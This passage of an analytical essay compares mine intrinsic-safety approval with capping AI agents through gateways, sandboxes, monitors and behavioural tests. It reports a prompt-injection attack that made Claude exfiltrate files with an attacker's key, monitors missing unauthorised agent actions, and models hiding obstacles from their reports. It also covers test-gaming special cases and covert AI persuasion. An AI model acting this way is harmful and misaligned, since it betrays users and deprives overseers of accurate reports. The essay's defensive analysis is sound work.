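where λ is the failure rate and t is the time since somebody last verified that the protection worked. To see the effect, take the two sides as equal. A device with a failure rate of 0.01 a year that nobody checks for ten years has a probability of

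1 − e^(−0.01 × 10) = 0.095,

or nearly 10 per cent. A device that fails ten times as often, but which someone checks every month, reaches only

1 − e^(−0.1/12) = 0.008,

or 0.8 per cent, before the next check. Explosion-proof enclosures benefit from this, since mine staff can inspect them often. A sealed circuit may be much more reliable, but it may also have no means of checking its protection.

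A shop can check an agent's gateway far more often than this. Suppose somebody accidentally loosens a rule in the gateway about once a year. The chance that the rule is wrong by the time of the check is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, with a yearly check and about 0.3 per cent with a daily one. If the gateway limits refunds to 50 dollars, the shop's software could request a 51-dollar refund to the shop's own account every morning and confirm that the gateway refuses it.

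The check detects only the failure it was designed to test for. If the gateway had stopped adding up refunds, it would still refuse the 51-dollar refund, so the shop needs a separate test for the total.

### Places for an agent

In IMDA's framework, the nearest equivalent of a zone is what an agent's tools can reach, which may be a sandbox, the organisation's internal systems or external systems, with either read-only or write access. An assessor could combine these three kinds of system and two levels of access into six classes.

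| Reach | Reading only | Writing too |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent can waste computing time | It can spoil its own test data |
| Internal systems | It can see confidential records | It can alter or delete the company's records |
| External systems | It can leak data through the addresses it requests | It can pay, publish or agree to a contract |

When IMDA assesses risk, it treats access to outside systems as making a failure more serious, because the agent can leak data to those systems or disrupt them. It also treats that access as making a failure more likely, because it exposes the agent to prompt injection. A mining engineer can classify a tunnel before anyone has chosen the equipment for it, but the classification of an agent's environment depends partly on the tools its owner gives it.

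Some organisations already apply different rules to AI agents depending on where they are used. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, gives its internal agents as much company information as possible. When it built its first agent for the public, it supplied only selected data and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent read them. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first allowed coding agents only for its own staff, on low-risk systems and without external tool servers. It is now extending them to other government agencies, with new controls on connections to those servers.

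Dayos, an automation company, instead grades the task. Its agent handles 60 per cent of IT requests automatically, needs an engineer's approval for 30 per cent and does not touch the rest, which include security changes. Dayos puts access requests in the automatic group because it considers them fully reversible. That seems optimistic, since withdrawing an attacker's access doesn't recover data they have already copied.

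### What certificates for agents cover

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes "behaviour certificates" that list the tools, files and commands an agent may use. Software loads the certificate with the agent and enforces it while the agent runs. Despite the name, the certificate mainly limits the agent's access and does not predict its behaviour.

In one example, an invoice contains an attacker's hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number. A certificate that restricts the agent to reading would stop it from scheduling the payment. The agent could still report the attacker's number to an employee, who might then make the payment by hand.

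Developers can issue these certificates, or a company can sign its own after inspecting the agent. The company's signature shows that it accepted the permissions, but not that an independent assessor examined them. Neelou and colleagues also warn that a misconfigured certificate can create a false sense of security.

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) also certify behaviour. Their *Agent Operational Envelope* defines what an agent may do in five parts: its permitted actions, its subject areas, rules that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and its level of autonomy. For a financial compliance agent, the permitted actions include reporting a suspicious transaction but not approving a loan. One rule that must always hold is that the agent never tells a customer about such a report.

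Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations, and a language model judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of the scenarios gets a *Trust Certificate* and can go into use. A person decides whether to approve an agent that scores between 80 and 95 per cent, and an agent that scores below 80 per cent is rejected. A cryptographic signature ties the certificate to one version of the agent's code, the model and the industry description, so a change to any of them invalidates the certificate.

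A circuit fails a spark test if it causes a single ignition, but an average score can hide a serious failure. Each test suite in Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study had 30 scenarios, so an agent that failed only one would score 96.7 per cent and pass, even if it failed by warning a money launderer about a report.

Tuan and Sanyal's design requires a certificate's test scenarios to cover at least 95 per cent of the applicable regulatory requirements. No agent in the pilot met that standard, and the scenarios generated by their method covered 48 per cent on average. The method detected 40 per cent of the faults they deliberately put into agents, while a simpler method detected 57 per cent. Their approach can still find errors that a list of permissions would miss. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, simulation exposed a faulty rule for converting names, which had made an agent miss two matches with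 a United Nations sanctions list.

Test results can also stop being relevant even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that applies to current conditions. Results from testing a trading agent in calm markets are still valid after a crash, but they are a poor guide to how the agent will trade then. Shajari's system would respond by reducing the agent's authority, perhaps by lowering its trading limits or requiring a person's approval. It could restore that authority later, but never above a ceiling set by the agent's owner.

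Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority. Suppose it approves an order under version 41 and queues it. If the trading limit falls before the order goes out, the current version becomes 42 and the gateway refuses the order. Methane readings similarly determine when surveying instruments may be used, since a surveyor may use one at 0.9 per cent methane but not at 1.0. Shajari tested version numbering only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker, and it works only if the system detects that conditions have changed.

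An assessor could approve a fixed limit using worst-case assumptions, and the company could vary the agent's authority within it. If the evidence used to adjust that authority turned out to be misleading, the loss would still stay within the fixed limit.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. Tuan and Sanyal describe a February 2026 Agent Standards Initiative from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers agents' identity, security and ability to work together. Shajari cites a NIST concept paper from the same year that treats changing identities and permissions as an emerging problem for standards. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but not for approving a particular agent. Some governments already require assessments. Vietnam classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance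 due in September 2027. Tuan and Sanyal complain that such frameworks specify what to verify but not how.

### A label for the refund agent

An approval modelled on intrinsic safety would differ from all three proposals. The sample approval below is for the shop's refund agent. Its limits come from the earlier fault analysis, and the other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved limit | The shop loses at most $20,000 in refunds with one fault or none, and $30,000 with two |
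| Approved place | One shop. The agent reads only the logged-in customer's orders and writes only through the refund tool. It has no email, web browsing or code execution |
| Protective parts | The gateway (version 3.2), a separate account holding $20,000, and the bank's monthly limit of $30,000 |
| Assumed input | Any message from a customer and any series of tool calls from the model |
| Attack test | Model X had a copy of the gateway's code and made 10,000 attempts to exceed the limit |
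| Checks in use | Daily test requests that the gateway must refuse, and a monthly comparison of refunds with orders |
| Free to change | The prompt, and the model if the new one is no better than model X at finding weaknesses |
| Needs a new review | Any new tool, permission or connected system, and any change to a protective part |
| Not approved | Whether the agent refunds the right customers, and what it tells them |

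The label does not specify a model, for the same reason that MSHA recommends giving only a capacitor's maximum value. The assessor specifies what the limit depends on and lets the company change the rest. The last line is meant to keep customers and managers from reading the label as a general endorsement of the agent.

### Does a new model end the approval?

The proposals for agents mostly treat a new model as a significant change. IMDA lists model updates among the material changes that may need a full governance review, while small prompt changes can get a lighter one. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate becomes invalid when the model version changes. Shajari does not presume that an agent keeps its authority after a change that could affect the evidence supporting that authority.

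These rules make sense if the approval depends on how the model behaved in tests, because one model's pass rate is weak evidence about another's. But the refund agent's 20,000-dollar limit comes from the gateway's total and the account balance. The assessor already assumed the model would request every refund it could, and no replacement can behave worse than that. A factory can likewise replace the computer behind a barrier without having the barrier reassessed.

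However, the new computer must not be able to apply more than the barrier's stated maximum, usually 250 volts. An agent's approval relies on a similar but easily overlooked assumption that the model won't find any mistakes in the gateway that the assessor may have missed. The old model might never have found such a mistake, but a more capable one could do so simply by trying other routes after a refusal. A model's skill at finding these gaps is therefore comparable to the computer's voltage, but nobody can measure it as reliably.

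The relation for failed protection shows how much this could matter. Suppose the old model would find a way past the gateway about once in 20 years of operation, and the new one about once in two years. The chance of it happening within a year rises from

1 − e^(−0.05) = 5 per cent to 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39 per cent,

although the gateway has not changed. In a circuit, λ depends mainly on the parts and their surroundings. For an agent, it also depends on how capable the model is. The account balance would still hold the loss to 20,000 dollars, unless the new model found a way around that too.

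A new model should not end this approval automatically, but a more capable one should trigger another attack test. The assessor would give the new model a copy of the gateway and its policy, somewhere it could do no damage, and ask it to get more money out than the limit allows. The assessor would not need to recalculate the limit or repeat tests of how well the agent behaves. If the model found no gap, one might still exist, but the test would at least have covered the model in use.

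The problem remains if the shop keeps the old model, because a dishonest customer can use a newer one to write messages that steer the shop's agent towards a gap. The assessor should therefore repeat the attack test when a much stronger model becomes available to the public, even if the shop has changed nothing.

This answer applies only where approval depends entirely on limits outside the model. If the shop also let its agent send free-form email, the possible harm would have no upper limit. Approval would then have to depend partly on how the model behaved, so replacing the model would end the approval.

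New tools, permissions and connections always need another review because they change the calculation. For example, a voucher tool would bypass the refund total. A new model may also come with tools, such as built-in web browsing, and the shop should then treat the update as both a new model and a new tool.

A connected system can also change without the shop doing anything. Suppose the payment company starts accepting refunds in other currencies, and the gateway still checks only the number. A refund of 50 Kuwaiti dinars, worth about 160 dollars, would pass the 50-dollar limit. The refund account would still run out at 20,000 dollars, but one of the two faults the shop can tolerate would already have occurred without its knowledge. The approval should require the payment company to announce such changes in advance and the gateway to refuse any call containing a field it does not recognise.

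## What useful work the limits cost, and the alternatives to a fixed limit

The refund agent can work under a tight approval because refunds are a narrow job, but many jobs need more than a tight limit allows. Mine operators have the same problem with electricity, and they use other kinds of protection where intrinsic safety allows too little power.

### What two watts can do

An intrinsically safe circuit normally supplies at most about 2 watts, according to PTB's announcement *A safety switch prevents a big bang* (2010). That is plenty for measuring and signalling. The instrument behind the 28-volt barrier draws 20 milliamperes at 18 volts, or 0.36 watts. But a household LED bulb takes about 8 watts, and a coal-cutting machine can need several hundred kilowatts. Motors are also difficult to make intrinsically safe because their windings are coils, which store energy. A winding of 0.1 henry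 carrying 2 amperes stores 0.2 joules, over 600 times methane's minimum ignition energy.

In research completed in 2012, Homce and colleagues found 207 portable intrinsically safe devices on sale with MSHA approval: 85 instruments, 75 communication and tracking devices, 26 flashlights, 11 methane detectors and 10 cap lamps. They also found 60 devices with comparable certificates from elsewhere but no MSHA approval, and only three of these did anything the approved devices could not. The separate US approval had therefore kept few functions of portable equipment out of mines. This comparison leaves out any products that nobody designed because 2 watts was too little.

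Fixed permissions suit agents with modest needs. A refund agent loses nothing by having no email tool. An agent told to "sort out the problem with this supplier" might need to read a contract, write to the supplier or release a payment, and nobody can say in advance which.

Iyer and Suresh Babu define an *over-block rate* to measure how much useful work a limit prevents. It is the share of tasks requiring authorization that fail because the software never showed the agent a tool it needed and could have obtained permission to use. An assessor needs this figure alongside the attack results, because a gateway that blocked everything would stop every attack. In the gateway tests described earlier, the loss ranged from almost no tasks to half of them or more.

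### Enclosures and sandboxes

*Electrical Equipment Explosion Protection Research*, from the US workplace safety research agency NIOSH, lists three ways to protect equipment: keeping the gas away from the circuit, limiting the circuit's energy, or containing the explosion. For motors and other powerful equipment, mines mostly contain the explosion in an explosion-proof enclosure. Any burning gas that escapes through the joints passes through long, narrow gaps between metal surfaces, which cool it too much to ignite the gas outside. A motor's shaft can pass through the enclosure wall with a similar gap around it.

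These boxes are heavy, and technicians have to switch off the power before opening one, but they can adjust, repair and replace intrinsically safe equipment while it is live. A box also depends on its joints. If it contains a switch that sparks in normal use, a single loose bolt may be enough to let an explosion out.

This helps explain why Calder and colleagues consider two-fault intrinsic safety several orders of magnitude less likely to fail, all else being equal. They cite Magison's 1998 handbook for this judgement and do not give failure rates. They also refer to the traditional zones, which keep explosion-proof boxes out of Zone 0, but acknowledge that the technical justification for these groupings is not well documented.

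The zones are better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the difference. Gas can be present all year (8,760 hours) in Zone 0 and is present for at least 100 hours a year in Zone 1. Equal risk would therefore require Zone 0 equipment to be at most about 88 times less likely to fail, which is less than two orders of magnitude. Explosion-proof boxes also have a good record over billions of hours of use, so a large relative difference doesn't necessarily mean they are dangerous.

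A sandbox is the closest equivalent for an AI agent, since any damage the agent does inside it stays there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different sandbox for each of three products.

| Product | Sandbox | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, when it runs code | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The agent can't work on files on the user's computer, or keep a workspace between sessions |
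| Claude Code | Limits on the developer's own computer, which let the agent write only in the project folder and block the network by default | The agent has to ask before going outside these limits |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contains only the folders the user selects | The company's security software can't see inside |

Anthropic had to relax the Cowork design to make it more reliable. At first, the software that runs the agent was inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved that software outside and kept the code that the agent writes and runs inside. It also moved local tool servers outside, because updates to the virtual machine broke them and some needed databases on the user's computer. Anthropic thinks the first change reduced security only minimally, since the virtual machine still controls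 which files and networks the agent's code can reach. The virtual machine no longer restricts the tool servers, so the company using Cowork has to decide which ones to trust.

A sandbox also needs openings, which are harder to make safe than the gap around a motor's shaft. The narrow gap stops the flame while the shaft transmits motion, but an opening in a sandbox carries data, which may be the agent's finished work or a stolen file. Cowork's sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher reported an attack in which a planted file contained instructions and the attacker's access key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now rejects any request that uses a key other than the one it issued for that session.

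### Supplies that cut off a spark

An electronic supply can provide more power than a resistor-limited one if it reacts to dangerous conditions quickly enough. Transistors or similar components divert or cut off excess voltage or current before it can ignite methane. MSHA's *Intrinsically Safe Active Voltage/Current Power Source Criteria* (2008) sets out the criteria for such supplies in US mines. The supply must stay safe after two faults, so a manufacturer may fit three copies of a limiting circuit so that one still works if two fail.

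MSHA can't practically make a spark at the exact moment the voltage rises too high, so it judges the overvoltage protection by its response time. It accepts 100 microseconds or less without further justification, provided the event does no damage that affects intrinsic safety. Any adjustable settings must be out of the user's reach, for example under resin, and special screws on the case are not enough.

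These supplies are also awkward to spark test. A supply may switch off at the first contact and take time to restart. With four wires in the spark apparatus, contacts are only about 55 milliseconds apart, so the supply could be off during thousands of the contacts that the tester counts as harmless. Using one wire lengthens the gap to about 618 milliseconds. Process Technology Online's *Rapid switch off instead of limitation* reports that PTB found the standard test unsuitable for such supplies and developed a version that restores full power before each spark.

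A full short circuit may not be the worst case either. MSHA gives the example of a supply that trips if the current suddenly jumps by 2 amperes or if it reaches 6 amperes. A rise from 4 to 6 amperes may make a more dangerous spark than a rise from zero to 6, presumably because the smaller jump is harder to detect. The tester therefore has to understand how the detector works to find the worst case.

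A later technology, Power-i, detects the spark itself. Current rises suddenly when contacts close and falls suddenly when they open, and the supply shuts down when it detects either change. PTB developed it with industrial partners to provide up to 50 watts. Control Engineering's *European debut of intrinsic safety breakthrough* lists LED lighting, industrial computers and valves among the uses for a 50-watt version.

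IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2015), the technical specification for Power-i, sets the required speed. Within 20 microseconds of the signal from the spark reaching the supply, the current must fall to 75 per cent or less of what ordinary intrinsic safety would allow. It must then fall to 50 per cent or less. In 20 microseconds, a 50-watt supply can deliver

50 × 0.00002 = 0.001 joules,

or 1 millijoule. In a full millisecond, it could deliver 50. One millijoule is still more than methane's minimum ignition energy, but the connected equipment and the metal contacts take some of it before it reaches the gas.

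Power-i works only if every part of the system lets the supply detect the spark. A capacitor in a lamp could smooth out the sudden change in current, so each device needs components that prevent this. Cable length matters too, because a signal takes about 2 microseconds to travel 400 metres. An assessor therefore has to consider the whole system. Gerlach and Johannsmeyer, in *Eigensichere „Power-i“-Technologie international auf dem Vormarsch*, explain that more general-purpose systems take more work to build and test. A supply for one known valve on a cable of known length can be much simpler.

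The Power-i specification excludes the two-fault level of protection (ia) and any circuit that software controls. Power-i therefore provides more power at a lower level of protection, and its designers still can't rely on software to detect a spark.

### A simple controller that takes over

Aircraft engineers use a related method, called *runtime assurance*, for software that is too complex to verify fully. ASTM International describes it in its standard practice F3269. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, flies the aircraft while a separate monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a limit. If it is, a switch gives control to a simpler recovery controller, which might level the wings and climb. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller thoroughly, but they don't need to trust the complex controller nearly as much.

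The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 metres per second, the monitor and switch take one second to respond, and the recovery controller can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second. By the time the aircraft levels out, it has lost

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 60 metres.

The switch must therefore happen at least 60 metres above the lowest permitted height. If the response took two seconds, the margin would be 80 metres, leaving the complex controller 20 metres less to work in. A slow monitor reduces the system's useful work as well as its safety.

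A shop could do something similar with its refund agent. If refunds rose to three times their usual rate, a fixed procedure could take over and send each request to an employee. This fallback works well because a late refund does little harm. Other tasks lack such a simple fallback. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records between databases, stopping it may leave both incomplete, so the company needs a tested way to restore the originals. A recovery controller also can't take back a harmful email after the agent has sent it.

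### Monitors that interrupt an agent

Some monitors, such as Claude Code's auto mode, use a model to judge each action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. This stops the agent from persuading the monitor to approve something. A quick filter checks each action that the fixed rules haven't already allowed, and the model reasons at length only about actions the filter flags.

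The figures below come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees and 52 real cases in which an agent tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| Check | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick filter, then longer reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

In a session of 100 harmless actions, the quick filter alone would wrongly block eight or nine. The full system would wrongly block only 0.4 on average, but it misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. Its miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

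Speed is less of a problem here than it is for Power-i, because the software can hold an action until the monitor has finished, while a spark cannot be paused. Detection is harder because unauthorised actions have no signal like the change in current that every spark produces. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

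Testing can improve a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The monitor missed 12 per cent of these attacks at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. But more capable models may learn to get past monitors, so a good result with one model is limited evidence about the next.

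Anthropic treats auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. The IEC similarly excluded Power-i from the highest level of protection. A company could use a monitor to reduce how often its agent causes trouble and still rely on a sandbox or a fixed limit for the worst case.

### Agents that use a whole computer

Tool permissions are least useful for an agent that operates a whole computer, because one tool can do almost everything. A customer service agent can still do its other work if a company removes its refund tool, but a computer-use agent can't operate the computer at all without mouse and keyboard control.

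The command line poses the same problem. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is practically the same as allowing any command. A developer might intend such a rule to allow tests, but it also allows programs that delete files or send them elsewhere.

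Like a large motor, such an agent needs protection that doesn't depend on keeping its power low. A company can run it in a virtual machine, block most network connections, and give it separate accounts with few rights. These measures work well for testing a website, where the whole job can take place in the sandbox. They give much less protection when the agent pays suppliers through a bank's website, because the payment has to leave the sandbox.

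Attacks may also succeed more often when agents work through a screen. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's models followed planted instructions more often in browser tasks than in tasks where tools returned text. The testers used their own browser connection, without the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, so the result may not apply to the finished products.

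### Who would accept a capped agent?

The best evidence on how people respond to restrictions comes from programmers using Claude Code. Anthropic reports that they approve 97 per cent of the tool's requests for permission. This does not by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do say no when the decision seems worth their attention.

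The experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence of fatigue. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Even so, a company that relies on approvals should not expect people to catch most dangerous actions, particularly late in a long session.

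Many users also turn permission requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. If a restriction interrupts people too often, they may turn it off and lose its protection.

Limits are easier to accept when they interrupt users less. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. Between requests, the agent could work freely inside the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability, and that work needing the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

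Companies also accept auto mode, though the evidence that it costs them little is weaker. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted it submit about 25 per cent more code changes, but the people who choose it may already be the heaviest users, and more changes do not necessarily mean more useful software. At the payroll company Gusto, the monitor blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions, which Anthropic presents as a sign that it is doing real work. False alarms could explain much of this. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in 26 actions is

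1 − 0.996²⁶ = 10 per cent.

When an action is wrongly blocked, the agent usually just has to find another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Mine operators can't switch off an inconvenient limit in this way, because the law requires approved equipment near the coal face. Companies using AI agents mostly choose their own limits, and they have reasons to raise them as the agents improve. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused twelve months earlier, and that its developers are more productive as a result. A voluntary cap will probably last longest on a narrow, repetitive job, where the agent rarely needs more than the cap allows. For broader work, a customer, insurer or regulator might have to insist on a cap.

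A compulsory limit can also keep out equipment that would make people safer. NIOSH notes that the IEC recognises 13 protection techniques, while MSHA generally recognises two. NIOSH asks whether other techniques would allow cheaper gas monitors that switch off machinery automatically, so that mines could install them in more places. A regulator for AI agents could face the same choice over an agent that repairs security flaws, because the agent can't do its job without permission to change the systems it protects.

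## Harm done through permitted actions, and the case for testing behaviour

A methane detector can hold an intrinsic safety approval and still give a false reading. Similarly, an AI agent that stays within all its approved limits can do its job badly enough to hurt people.

### Inside the limits

Suppose the shop's refund agent issues 20 refunds a day, averaging 40 dollars, and one in 20 is undeserved. The shop loses 40 dollars a day. Every 25 days, total refunds reach 20,000 dollars, the gateway stops the agent, and an employee reviews the account. Spotting 25 undeserved refunds among 500 is hard, so the employee may well restart the agent. After 500 days the shop has lost 20,000 dollars, its whole approved limit, although the gateway has worked correctly throughout. The limit caps the loss between one check and the next, so it limits the total loss only if the person checking notices what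 went wrong.

An agent can cause harm without making a tool call, simply by giving wrong advice. If it tells a customer that a gas heater is safe in a closed bedroom, the customer could die of carbon monoxide poisoning, and the gateway would have had nothing to check.

A coding agent can do harm even if it may only edit one project folder. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, imagine an agent that has to fix a bug but instead writes special cases for the exact inputs in the tests. All the tests pass, but the bug remains for every other input. They also imagine a customer service agent that immediately offers a full refund to anyone who complains. Customers rate it highly, but it may attract opportunistic complaints.

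The closest match to a detector's false reading is an agent's false report on its own work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the omissions. But instructions are a prompt-layer control, and a user who reads that a job is finished has little reason to look for a missing file.

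### Persuasion by an agent with no tools

An agent without tools would pass any test of its permissions, but it can still change what people believe. Two 2026 studies measured how much chatbots can change beliefs through conversation, and their results seem to conflict.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the larger effects in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political.

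| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's.

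The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, and it was more persuasive than the coached debaters. It lost this advantage when the experimenters limited it to a person's length and speed, about 55 words in 92 seconds. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well across the groups. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, which suggests that false claims also persuade.

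A cap on words and speed is the closest equivalent to an energy limit for persuasion. The experimenters set the length through the prompt, but ordinary software could enforce both limits. The cap reduced an effect of about 14 points by about 4, which left the AI as persuasive as a coached elite debater. It would also make the agent slower and less informative for people who only wanted an answer.

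In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised about 7 pence more. Most of these effects did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months.

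All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which somebody tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

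| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words in a conversation | 212 words |

The change of 1 point has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could be zero.

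Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Rarity does not fully explain the result, because people with more openings changed their views no more than the rest. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation. Participants also rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased, and were less willing to keep using it.

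The two studies are compatible. Velez and colleagues found a large effect when they arranged an openly persuasive conversation, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The difference is how often such conversations happen. A fundraising agent that contacts donors can start one every time, so the larger figures are the better guide to its effect, while the smaller figures better fit a general assistant that waits for questions. However, the hidden instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company willing to annoy its users could have told its assistant to argue harder.

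An assessor couldn't have worked out any of these figures from the chatbots' permissions. Even measuring the AI's persuasiveness in one setting would have given a badly wrong estimate for the other.

### The case for testing behaviour

Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should study AI agents as they study people and animals, by observing them, changing their surroundings and working out what strategy explains their actions. They are objecting to scores that record only whether an agent succeeded. If two agents A and B get the same score M but differ in some property φ that matters, so that

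M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B),

then the score cannot reveal the property. They don't discuss fixed limits, and they regard formal verification as complementary to their own approach. But the argument applies to limits too. A careful refund agent and a careless one both stay below 50 dollars, so an assessor who checks only the limit can't tell them apart.

They propose three lines of work. The first is to examine the agent's whole chain of actions, for example to see whether a code change solves the general problem or only passes the tests. The second is to vary one feature of the environment at a time. In earlier work, they intercepted web pages on their way to shopping agents and changed prices, ratings and promotional nudges. The agents were far more sensitive than people to all three. The third is to study groups of agents, since an agent that is cautious by itself may take more risks when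 it competes.

The shop could easily use the second method by sending the refund agent the same complaint a hundred times, changing only the customer's tone or whether the complaint mentions a lawyer. If angry customers got refunds that polite ones didn't, the shop would have found a fault that capping refunds would not reveal.

Reading thousands of action records by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model to judge the results of this kind of testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent. It recommends such judges for exploring and sorting results rather than for certification.

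### Which sequences of actions are acceptable?

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see which still work for military agents. Testers of ordinary software sort possible inputs into classes and test an example from each. Testers of an agent have to judge a sequence of actions, and two sequences that look alike may have very different consequences.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent reassigns military units. It moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another, which is harmless. It also moves the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force goes into action, which leaves the force exposed. A tester who sorts actions by type would class both as "reassign a unit" and might test only the first.

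Anyone writing an envelope has the same difficulty. A permission to reassign units allows both moves. To exclude the second, the permission would have to refer to the battle plan, the timing and what each unit was doing, and somebody would have to anticipate all of that. Even a person watching the agent might not be able to tell the difference, because an agent that changes priorities in response to new intelligence can produce exactly the same orders as one that has misunderstood the commander.

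An envelope does have one advantage over testing. It can list a few effects that must not happen and block every action that might cause them, including some harmless ones, without having to describe good conduct. For example, software could refuse to move any screening unit in the six hours before an attack unless the commander confirmed it. The rule would sometimes delay a sensible move, but it would have stopped the dangerous one. Mining assessors are pessimistic in the same way when they treat two copper tracks as touching because the gap between them is slightly too small.

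This reply only partly succeeds, because someone still has to know that screening units matter. An assessor of mining equipment has only one harm to prevent, ignition, and knows that every route to it requires energy. But a commander could write a long list of forbidden effects and still leave out the one that matters.

Richard and colleagues reach a fairly similar position. They think current evidence cannot support a broad claim that an agent is acceptable, but that narrower claims might be supportable, such as that an agent suits one role under stated conditions, or that software checks the agent's most consequential actions against rules before they take effect. They inferred this from published methods and did not test any agents. They also warn that operating conditions are harder to specify in war than on a road, because an enemy tries to change them.

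### What 3,000 clean trials show

A behavioural test may produce a very good result, such as 3,000 trials without a failure. If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, this gives

0.999^3,000 = 0.05.

An agent that bad would pass only one time in 20, so 3,000 clean trials give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. If the agent then takes a million actions a day, the result still allows up to

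1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 failures a day.

The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the trials can't show that. With one failure in the 3,000 trials, the figure would rise to about 1,600 a day. The tester would need about 3 million clean trials to show that there was probably less than one failure a day, and about 1.1 billion to show that there was probably less than one a year.

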